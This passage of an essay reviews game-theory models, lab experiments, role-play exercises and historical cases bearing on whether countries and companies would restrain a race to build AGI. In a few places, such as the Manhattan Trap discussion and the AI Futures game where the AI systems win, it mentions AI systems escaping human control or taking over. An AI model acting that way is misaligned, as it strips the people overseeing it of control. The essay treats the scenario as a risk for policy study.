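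The model is of little use for judging whether countries would stop, though. In it, AGI arrives whether or not they hurry, and c measures only the harm that hurrying adds. It therefore can't show whether the two countries would agree to build nothing if even careful development were too dangerous. Abraham and colleagues also assume that governments set the pace for their companies, which the American government does not currently do. And c is the same whether one country hurries or both do. If a second racer made catastrophe more likely, a country could reduce the danger by staying out, and might do so if the danger were large enough.

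### When the race lasts for years

Countries can change course during a race, so Abraham and colleagues also model one with many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round. Until it does, each country collects returns, such as revenue from less capable AI.

Suppose first that each country picks a pace and sticks to it. With c at 5, a country gains 7 by hurrying alone when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, an average of nine rounds pass before the one in which it arrives. For restraint to be worthwhile, a careful country has to earn only about 0.8 more than a hasty one in each of those nine rounds. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 7 more per round.

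For companies, interim returns probably favour haste, because a developer that slows down alone loses customers long before anyone builds AGI. When c is 20, a single round favours restraint, but if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, an extra 0.9 per round for the hasty side is enough to bring back the prisoner's dilemma. Restraint is therefore not necessarily easier when AGI is distant, because earnings made before it arrives then carry more weight.

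The threat of retaliation can help sustain restraint. Under a grim trigger strategy, both countries are careful until one hurries, and then both hurry for good. If interim returns are the same at either pace, the country that hurries first gains an edge for only one round, worth 1.2 at a 10% chance of AGI per round. But it also ensures that AGI will eventually arrive from a hasty race, a loss of c. Restraint therefore holds whenever c is above 1.2, a tenth of the one-round threshold, so even the two countries in the prisoner's dilemma can keep each other careful.

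The threat only works if each country can tell that the other has cheated, which is why verification matters so much to treaties. A round is in effect the time it takes to notice cheating. If AGI had a 50% chance of arriving before anyone noticed, c would have to exceed 6. Restraint gets harder to maintain as AGI gets closer, because a country that cheats may reach AGI before the other can punish it.

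### When a pause would be stable

Roussel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a pause on superintelligence. In their model, a safe victory is worth 1. A country whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so W = 1 means the loser gets nothing. An uncontrolled superintelligence is worth −C to both sides. If a racing country wins, its system is safe with probability s, which they set at 85%, whereas a pausing country's system is always safe if it wins.

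The last variable, σ, stands for technological uncertainty. In the formulas, a higher σ makes a small edge matter less. Between equal rivals, a country that races while the other pauses has an 82% chance of winning when σ is 0.1 and a 68% chance when σ is 0.2.

Take equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5. A country that breaks the pause wins 82% of the time, but each win is worth only 0.85 − 0.15C because of the danger. Breaking the pause stops being worthwhile when C reaches about 1.6. For equal rivals in general, a mutual pause is stable when

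C ≥ W(1 − e^(−b)) / (2(1 − s)) − 1

and pausing pays even if the rival races when

C ≥ sW(e^b − 1) / (2(1 − s)) − 1

where b is (1 − s)/σ. With s at 85%, the thresholds are:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Mutual pause is stable from | Pausing alone pays from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |

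When W is 1, total defeat is worth 0, so a C of 1.6 means that going from defeat to catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as going from victory to defeat. A government that thinks human extinction is twice as bad on this scale would already be past the threshold for a mutual pause. To pause alone, it would have to think extinction is about nine times as bad.

Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds". In the first row of the table, a C below 1.6 puts equal rivals in Preemption, where both race. Above 8.9, they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, they are in Trust, a coordination game. Within that range, greater fear makes agreement easier. At C = 2, a country has to be 79% sure that its rival will pause before it pauses too, but at C = 5 only 20% sure.

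The remaining world, Subversion, arises only when the rivals are unequal. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both kept the same pace, with W and σ still at 1 and 0.1. Once C reaches about 1, the leader does best to pause whatever its rival does. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33% by racing while the leader pauses, so it keeps racing until C reaches about 3.7. Hostility probably matters too. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyses when states deploy a technology before learning to make it safe, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard does not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

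Calling any of this a moratorium is seriously misleading, because in the formulas somebody always builds superintelligence. Two countries that pause are still in a race there, a slow and perfectly safe one that each has an even chance of winning.

The results change if a country that pauses stops for good and can't win. Suppose both countries value the present world at 0.5, halfway between victory and defeat. With W = 1, the threshold for a stable mutual halt rises from 1.6 to 2.3, because a country that breaks the halt is now sure to win. A country never gains by stopping alone, however terrible the catastrophe, because its rival's system has the same 15% chance of causing one whether or not anyone competes with it. This eliminates Safe Harmony, which existed in the original model only because a country that paused alone could still finish first with a safe system and so prevent the catastrophe.

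The 15% risk is also only loosely based on evidence. Roussel and colleagues derive it from surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, and from an older survey's estimate of a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Those estimates are for advanced AI in general and don't measure how much of the danger a pause would remove. If racing carried a 5% risk instead, the threshold for a mutual pause would rise to 2.9.

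Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimate of C is rising. They cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. These show that governments noticed the danger, but they are weaker evidence that governments now think it outweighs the prize, since the White House called winning the race imperative in 2025.

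### Racing at an expected loss

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models the end of the race, when two developers could each deploy AGI and each expects the other to deploy if it doesn't. The first to deploy pays for the deployment and, if the system is safe, takes the whole prize. If the system is unsafe, both developers suffer the same damage.

Suppose the prize is worth 25, deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would do 100 in damage to each developer. The developer that deploys expects to gain 20 from the prize, lose 20 from a possible catastrophe and pay 10 to deploy, for a total of −10. The one that waits expects −20, because it faces the same risk with no chance at the prize. Both expect to end up worse off than if nobody had built AGI, but the developer that deploys expects to lose less than the one that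 waits, so each tries to go first.

Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", which in this example runs from 12.5 to 37.5. Below 12.5, being first isn't worth the cost of deployment. Above 37.5, the developer that deploys expects to gain. If the damage doubles to 200, the top of the range rises to 62.5 and the bottom stays where it is, so racing is self-defeating over a wider range of prizes.

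The damage cancels out of the decision here for the same reason c did in the RAND model when the rival was sure to hurry. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so expecting a worse war does discourage it from striking first.

Danger can even speed up the race. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's has only 70%. It then believes that deploying first would lower the chance of damage by 10 percentage points, which gives it another reason to hurry. The greater the possible damage, the stronger that reason. Tan calls this added incentive the "saviour premium".

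Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. His conclusion assumes that if one developer waits, its rival will deploy. If both waited, each would expect a payoff of 0, which is better than −10. Tan says Abraham and colleagues describe countries before a race begins, whereas his own model describes developers already in one. If so, fear of catastrophe can hold rivals back early on, but not once each is convinced that the other will go ahead. A warning shot might then achieve more than Tan expects if it convinced each side that the other had become afraid.

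The winner's share also matters. In the example, if the loser were promised a quarter of the prize, neither developer would gain by going first, because deploying and waiting would both be worth −15.

### More rivals and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI among any number of teams. Each team has a randomly drawn skill level and chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care builds AI first. The less careful that team was, the more likely a disaster is.

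Two other quantities affect how much care teams take. One, μ, is the range of skill: the larger it is, the less a team can gain by cutting corners. The other, e, is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If there are n teams and none of them knows how skilled any team is, including itself, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(en)

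or zero when that is negative. With μ and e both at 1, two teams have a 50% chance of disaster and five have an 80% chance. Halving the enmity cuts these to zero and 60%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour mergers, joint projects and anything else that builds trust between teams.

They also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is:

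| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody's skill | 0% |
| Their own skill only | 33% |
| Both teams' skill | 42% |

A weak team has a reason to cut corners when each team knows only its own skill. When both teams' skill is public, the leader cuts corners if the other is close behind. More teams generally increase the danger, but if skill is private and matters a lot, extra teams can reduce it, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

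Later work narrows the warning about information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can reduce competition if states learn that they are far apart, or intensify it if they learn that they are close. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly raises the chance of victory, which agrees with the effect of a low σ in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

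AI developers know a good deal about each other because they publish their models' test scores and customers compare the products. According to the game-theory models, that knowledge should make a race less intense if there is a clear leader and more intense if it is close. The race between OpenAI and Anthropic looks more like a close one.

A leader may be able to persuade a laggard to hold back by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, since each side loses something by breaking it. But if pre-eminence is very rewarding, the pact prevents a race only when the gap between the two is neither very large nor very small.

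### Whether the prize is worth winning

The value of winning is an assumption in all these models. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that winning a race to superintelligence may be worth much less than advocates of racing think. They accept the advocates' main assumption, that superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage, and ask what else would follow from it.

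If the assumption is true and well known, rivals will see a superintelligence project as a threat to their survival. They may attack its data centres before it is finished, perhaps betting that a limited strike won't lead to nuclear war. If their spies can steal the work instead, rivals can keep up and the lead disappears. Better security reduces theft but makes an attack more likely. A rival might hold off attacking if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which builds on this argument, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

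A country that avoided war would still have to control the system. A system that could defeat every army would be extremely dangerous if it escaped control, and progress fast enough to produce that advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. If the country did keep control, a few officials or executives would hold the same overwhelming power over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman point out that an American victory might therefore end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect.

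They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their name for a coordination game. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0, although their printed table swaps these last two numbers. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will. However, the argument is circular, because the payoffs already make winning the race worth only a fifth as much as mutual restraint.

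In another, less encouraging example of theirs, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance China will build one, and it considers the resulting Chinese domination as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, even though it would prefer that neither country did. It would stop if it put the chance of China building one below 10%.

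An advocate of racing could reply that the advantage would be large but not decisive, so nobody would start a war over it, but that would also weaken the reason to race. The argument for racing is strongest if superintelligence brings total dominance and rivals don't realise this until it is too late to respond. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a project needing so much electricity and so many chips and staff could stay hidden.

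Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the military advantage. They argue that an AI system might allow one country to dominate the rest only if it were far ahead of its competitors, not just slightly ahead. A large lead is also hard to keep. They say observers generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, and only the top level keeps out the most capable state hackers. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of the leader's models, or sabotage the leader's data centres.

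They then revise the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 3 if neither races, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. They cut the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because racing is so dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because victory may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

That is true only in a narrow sense. Racing and restraint are now equally good if the rival holds back, but racing is still better if the rival races, with a payoff of 1 rather than 0. A country with the slightest doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race. The case for restraint depends on their claim that racing provokes the rival to race, and on whether deterrence and agreements can discourage racing.

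### The unilateralist's curse

Someone may build AGI too early even if nobody cares about winning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which everyone wants what is best for the world and any member can act alone. If the action is a bad idea, one member who misjudges it is enough to cause the harm.

Suppose ten developers could each build a dangerous AGI, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9^10, or 35%. So even if none of them is greedy or reckless, there is a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. With five developers the chance is 41%, and with twenty it is 88%.

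Bostrom and colleagues give several historical examples. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia for hunting, and their descendants became a national plague. Many others could have released rabbits but hadn't. Joseph Rotblat, who later left the Manhattan Project, realised in 1939 that a uranium bomb might be possible and at first decided to tell nobody. Other physicists may have kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, Rotblat changed his mind and told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project.

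The 65% figure assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently. But their mistakes will overlap, because they read the same research and hire each other's staff. If they always made the same mistakes, the figure would be only 10%. However, AI developers also have a financial interest in concluding that their systems are safe, so each is probably more likely to reach that conclusion wrongly than the example assumes.

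Developers can correct for the curse by pooling their evidence of danger, which need not mean revealing how close they are to AGI, and by raising their standards. A developer that is about to go ahead when nobody else has should take the others' restraint as a sign that it may be wrong. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, an actor in a group of four should go ahead only if its estimate of the action's net benefit is at least one standard deviation of its likely error. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that people wrongly assume the curse afflicts any group of agents, even those who allow for it. But when there is a prize for going first, a company that doubts its own judgement may lose to a more confident one.

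The same arithmetic applies to stopping. If a pause is a good idea but all ten developers must agree to it, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the pause fails 65% of the time. Majority rule would help in both cases if the majority could bind the rest, because the chance that six or more of the ten would make the same mistake is about one in 7,000.

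## Experiments on shared danger and simulated AI races

Game-theory models assume that players calculate correctly and act in their own interest. Real people don't reliably do either, so researchers have paid volunteers to play similar games. They designed most of these experiments with climate change in mind, but the results are also relevant to AGI because the games test whether people will each give something up to prevent a disaster that would harm them all.

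### Paying to avoid a shared loss

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues put volunteers in groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, each player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the group.

An equal share of the target was €20 each, so a group that split the cost evenly kept €20 per person.

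| Chance of losing everything | Expected money per player if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The groups facing a 10% risk were right not to pay for the target. At a 90% risk, every player was far better off if the group succeeded, yet half the groups failed, most of them narrowly. Each player could hope that somebody else would pay the last few euros. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated the 90% condition and also tested groups whose members started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. In those groups, the poorer players bore an unfair share of the cost.

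The median AI researcher puts the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, which is below the lowest risk Milinski tested. This suggests that people will rarely give up much to avoid a danger they consider unlikely. Restraint could still be worthwhile for humanity, since the players could lose only money and had to give up half of it for safety.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they needed to pay, but nobody knows at what level of capability an AGI system becomes dangerous. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how much this kind of uncertainty matters. When players knew the threshold, fear of missing it turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and groups nearly always avoided the catastrophe. When they were unsure where the threshold lay, the prisoner's dilemma returned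 and cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do made little difference.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they measured how much uncertainty it takes to undermine cooperation. They put 500 students at a German university into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap poker chips, at €0.10 each, and ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group's total fell below a threshold, each member lost €15. The threshold averaged 150 chips, so a group's 100 cheap chips were not enough to reach it.

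An expensive chip cost its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere in a range R chips wide, one more chip cut the chance of catastrophe by 1/R, which was worth 15/R to the buyer. Buying it therefore paid only when

15/R > 0.95

or when R was below about 15.8. The group's interest was different. An expensive chip cost the group as a whole only €0.50, and even with a range of 100 it saved the ten members €1.50 in expected losses. So the group always did best to buy complete safety, but its members had a selfish reason to do so only when the range was narrow.

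| Threshold (chips) | Groups that made themselves completely safe | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results changed sharply at about the point the formula predicts. When the range was wide, players contributed more than self-interest required, but not nearly enough, and their promises became much less reliable.

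The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose danger is equally likely to begin at any of the next 100 steps in capability, and a developer can decide whether the world takes one more step. Stopping one step earlier lowers the risk by one percentage point, while the developer bears the whole commercial cost. If danger were known to begin within two steps, stopping one step earlier would lower the risk by 50 points.

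Cooperating on AGI is harder than cooperating in the chip game in one way. Every player's chips count toward a total, whereas much of the danger from AI depends on the most capable system, so a careful developer may achieve nothing if a rival continues. However, a few companies that watch each other closely may cooperate better than ten anonymous students. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that two profit-seeking companies can hold each other to a safe pace when the danger is great enough, but the companies in their model can see the point at which development becomes unsafe.

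### Whether warnings would help

Better tests might narrow the uncertainty as AI approaches the dangerous level. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested the effect of narrowing uncertainty with 240 people at an Australian university. Their game resembled Milinski's, with $40 per player, but a group that fell short always lost 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some of those received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

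| What the group knew | Average total paid | Groups that paid at least $120 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 | $101 | 30% |
| Warning: $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| Warning: $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

The vaguer warning had no clear effect. The precise one significantly raised payments in the second half of the game, although with only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 70% and 30% could be due to chance. Even with the precise warning, only two of the ten groups paid the $132 ($22 per player) needed to be completely safe.

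The 30% result makes cooperation look worse than it was. With a threshold anywhere from $0 to $240, a group maximising its total earnings would have paid about $107 and accepted the remaining risk, because complete safety was too expensive. These groups paid $101 on average, close to the best joint decision. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment is better evidence that uncertainty destroys cooperation, because their groups failed to buy safety that was worth the price.

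A precise warning about AI would be hard to produce, because developers would first need a common scale for measuring the danger, and they don't even agree on what AGI is. Barrett and Dannenberg also point out that warnings may come too late to act on. They recommend adding a clearly defined penalty when the natural danger is too vague to deter people, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

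Promises and interim targets can help too. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which software made three players pay nothing for the first three rounds and the other three pay the maximum. The players who had paid nothing kept paying much less, but groups avoided catastrophe far more often when everyone could announce what they intended to give. In another experiment, a target for the middle of the game modestly improved the chance of reaching the final target. Players in both experiments knew the final threshold, so promises and interim targets might help less with AGI.

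### Uncertainty about the prize

Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a pause becomes more stable as uncertainty increases, seems to contradict the experiments because it involves a different kind of uncertainty. Countries in the model are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take to win. A country that isn't sure it can win by racing has less to gain from breaking a pause. The model has no hidden danger line, because racing always carries the same 15% risk.

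Both findings can be true, because doubt about the prize makes cheating less tempting, while doubt about where disaster starts makes each act of restraint seem less useful. AGI developers face both kinds of doubt, and progress may reduce one faster than the other. Each more capable model is evidence that the prize is within reach, but if it causes no disaster, developers learn only that the danger starts at some higher level of capability. If doubt about the prize fades first, racing could become more attractive well before anyone knows where the danger starts.

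### A paid race between two companies

The climate games have a shared danger but no prize for getting ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 online participants in a race, each playing a company against one rival. In every round a company chose safe development, which moved it forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more points immediately. Races lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the company in front at the end won 100 points.

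Unsafe choices increased the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. For a company that chose unsafe development in every round, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the condition. A company that chose it in a third of the rounds faced a third of that risk.

These rules make cheating very tempting. In a nine-round race in the 90% condition, two companies that always played safe would get 59 points each, while two that never did could expect about seven. But a company whose rival always played safe could take the whole prize by making one unsafe choice, with only a 10% risk of a setback.

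Participants often chose unsafe development in all three conditions. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no measurable difference, perhaps because one unsafe choice against a safe rival paid well at either level. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their choices either.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a participant would choose unsafe development. When the race was level and a participant had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, which gives the study its title. Among people who had just played safe against a safe rival, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The pattern didn't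 hold for people who had just played unsafe against a safe rival.

Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after both of their planned hypotheses had failed, so the patterns need to be tested again on new participants. The experiment also can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices, since nobody played without a rival. A setback in the experiment hurt only the company that had taken the risk, whereas an AGI catastrophe would hurt everyone, including competitors.

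The stakes in all of these experiments were small. Hurlstone's players took home about $20 on average, including a $10 show-up fee, and Barrett and Dannenberg made sure that nobody could lose their own money. Many of the players were students, and their games were short. An AI company's chief executive has far more to lose and to gain, and answers to investors. Governments can bargain for months and punish each other afterwards. The differences between conditions, such as a known and an unknown threshold, are more likely to carry over to the real world than the success rates, so Milinski's results don't imply that half of all attempts to prevent a serious danger will succeed.

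### Role-played AI races

Role-playing exercises are more realistic about who makes the decisions, but they have no money at stake and much looser rules. The best known is Intelligence Rising. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that four teams typically play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, and Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter had failed.

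By 2024 facilitators had run 43 games over four years, with players ranging from students to government officials. Races between the teams tended to make the simulated world less stable, and avoiding catastrophe usually depended on international cooperation. Players repeatedly negotiated agreements but had trouble making them last. Companies' interests clashed with those of their governments, teams stole each other's work through cyberattacks, and unexpected crises upset players' plans.

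These patterns come from the facilitators' experience of the games, and they don't give a rate of cooperation to compare with Milinski's 50%. The facilitators also help decide what happens when a team takes a risk. If the game's creators think an uncontrolled race ends in disaster, races in the game will tend to end that way. Intelligence Rising is better evidence of what players find hard, such as trusting an agreement they can't check, than of how likely a catastrophe is.

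*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six RAND sessions that used a narrower scenario to study how the American government might respond to a Chinese AGI programme. Participants played advisers to the president. They received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion project to reach AGI within 12 months. Later in the scenario, a leading American company said it had reached what it considered AGI and asked for government support.

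Participants disagreed according to what they already believed about AGI. Those who thought it would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if that meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Participants who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Many wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a claim to have built AGI was true and whether the lead would last.

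The size of the first-mover advantage and the fear of catastrophe divided these participants much as the game-theory models suggest. But the scenario told everyone that China was racing, which is the most disputed fact. The fictional project was also about 25 times the size of China's real national AI fund. The sessions therefore provide little evidence about whether American officials would start a race when China's intentions were unclear.

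Two games of a tabletop exercise called AI Futures ended in opposite ways, apparently because of assumptions like this. In one game, the script had unusually competent American leaders who were worried about AI lead an international agreement to pause. The pause held and the humans won easily. In the other game, China's leaders were the worried and competent ones, everyone else behaved roughly as expected, and the AI systems won easily. China's willingness to stop was not enough because it had much less leverage over the other players than the United States did.

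## Valuable technologies that were given up or held back

Governments, companies and scientists have sometimes turned down technologies worth billions of dollars. These decisions test the claim that someone will always build a technology if the rewards are large enough. They are a better test than experiments, in which volunteers give up a small amount of money at most.

### Whether technology is inevitable

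Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argues in *The future of AI is already written* that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely fixed the course of civilisation, so people can only choose whether to speed it up. The entrepreneur Luke Drago quotes the essay at length and disputes it in *Technocalvinism*.

Mechanize argues that inventions come soon after they become possible. The computing power needed to train GPT-4, for example, became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. But the gap can be much longer. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) points out that Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin's effect on bacteria in 1928, yet nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. Drago adds that the peoples of ancient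 Mexico put wheels on toys but never on carts. A determinist can always answer that the carts would have come eventually, but someone who fears AGI would gladly accept a delay of a few centuries.

Mechanize also makes a better, narrower argument. People can refuse nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, so the real test is a technology with no good substitute, such as nuclear weapons. Several countries built those despite efforts to stop them. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which were given up. Many countries can therefore resist even a technology with no good substitute, but nine have nuclear weapons today. If a single AGI could cause a catastrophe, most countries' decisions not to build one would offer little protection.

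People have wrongly called technologies inevitable before. In 1998 the physicist Richard Seed said of human cloning, "If I don't do it, someone else will." A *Wired* cover story in 2001 predicted the first human clone within 12 months, but there is still no confirmed case. Karpf explains in *The myth of technological inevitability* that a rogue scientist would have needed a laboratory, a team willing to deceive its own university, and a lot of money for a procedure that had taken 277 attempts to produce Dolly the sheep. He thinks AI executives now make the same claim of inevitability to avoid explaining why AGI would be desirable. The journalist Garrison Lovely also wrote in The Guardian that no technology is inevitable, "not even something as tempting as AGI". But AGI developers already have what the would-be cloners lacked, including enormous private funding and the legal right to do their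 work.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) treats disputes about AI's future largely as philosophical disagreements about the history of technology. Historical cases can at least show which versions of the inevitability claim are false.

### Three resisted temptations

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects such cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* includes cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would not fall directly on them. A company that drops an unprofitable product doesn't qualify, and the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the AI winters separately for a similar reason.

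Researchers at AI Impacts find candidate technologies by brainstorming, asking people and reading. They then work out what stopped each one, and compare what happened with what might have happened otherwise to estimate how much value was lost. By 2023 they had investigated three cases, which Jeffrey Heninger wrote up in the series *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023).

One such technology is a form of geoengineering that would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Heninger estimates it would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. He treats its risks as much smaller than those of climate change, though many opponents of geoengineering would dispute this.

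Scientists published little on geoengineering until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, an eminent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo. The number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009. But the two outdoor spraying experiments that researchers had tried to run since 2010 never went ahead. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, which made it hard to fund, and small environmental groups campaigned against particular tests. Governments won't use a technology that nobody has shown to be safe, and opponents of geoengineering prevent the experiments that could show whether it is.

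Nuclear power met more varied resistance. France gets about 70% of its electricity from it, while Italy closed its plants after a referendum that followed the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Germany decided to close its plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and led to about 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution, according to a study that AI Impacts cites.

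American regulators never banned nuclear power, but they kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. To estimate the loss, Heninger supposes that better rules would have made nuclear electricity $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, and that it replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year:

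800 million × $20 = $16 billion a year

Cleaner air would also save about 20,000 lives a year. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, it would bring almost no direct saving and prevent only about 2,000 deaths.

In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them, which tests a vaccine faster than waiting for people to catch the disease. About 38,000 people volunteered for Covid-19 challenge trials, but researchers ran the first one only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have brought vaccines two months sooner. A study described in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* estimates one to eight months.

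Heninger starts from an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $10 trillion to $22 trillion and at least 1.1 million lives over 25 months. Two months' share of that is $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives. His second method, which compares American deaths before and after vaccines arrived, gives only 20,000 lives. Neither method shows how quickly factories would have produced the extra doses.

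Ethics boards, which must approve medical research, were the main obstacle. A board gets the blame if a study harms volunteers but almost no credit if it saves lives. Rick Korzekwa, in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, thinks this is one reason regulators, who don't share in the gains, can hold back enormously valuable technologies. A regulator with the power to block frontier models might behave the same way, whereas a company's own safety team works for people who profit from release.

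Korzekwa's biggest doubt about the three cases is who would have received the money. A worldwide gain of trillions from geoengineering comes to about $10 billion a year for a single large country. A vaccine maker might have earned a few billion more by finishing two months early, but it could not charge for every life saved or every business that reopened. These amounts are still large enough to be tempting, but they are much smaller than the headline figures.

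### Four cases from biology

In the early 1970s, molecular biologists wanted to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. They expected it to lead to new medicines, crops and industrial products, but some feared that it could turn harmless bacteria into dangerous ones. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking colleagues to suspend two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these as giving bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria.

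Many scientists protested the recombinant DNA pause, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and decided to resume the research under strict rules. The following year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) published guidelines that required stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. For some experiments, scientists had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of the research, so it could punish violations by withholding money.

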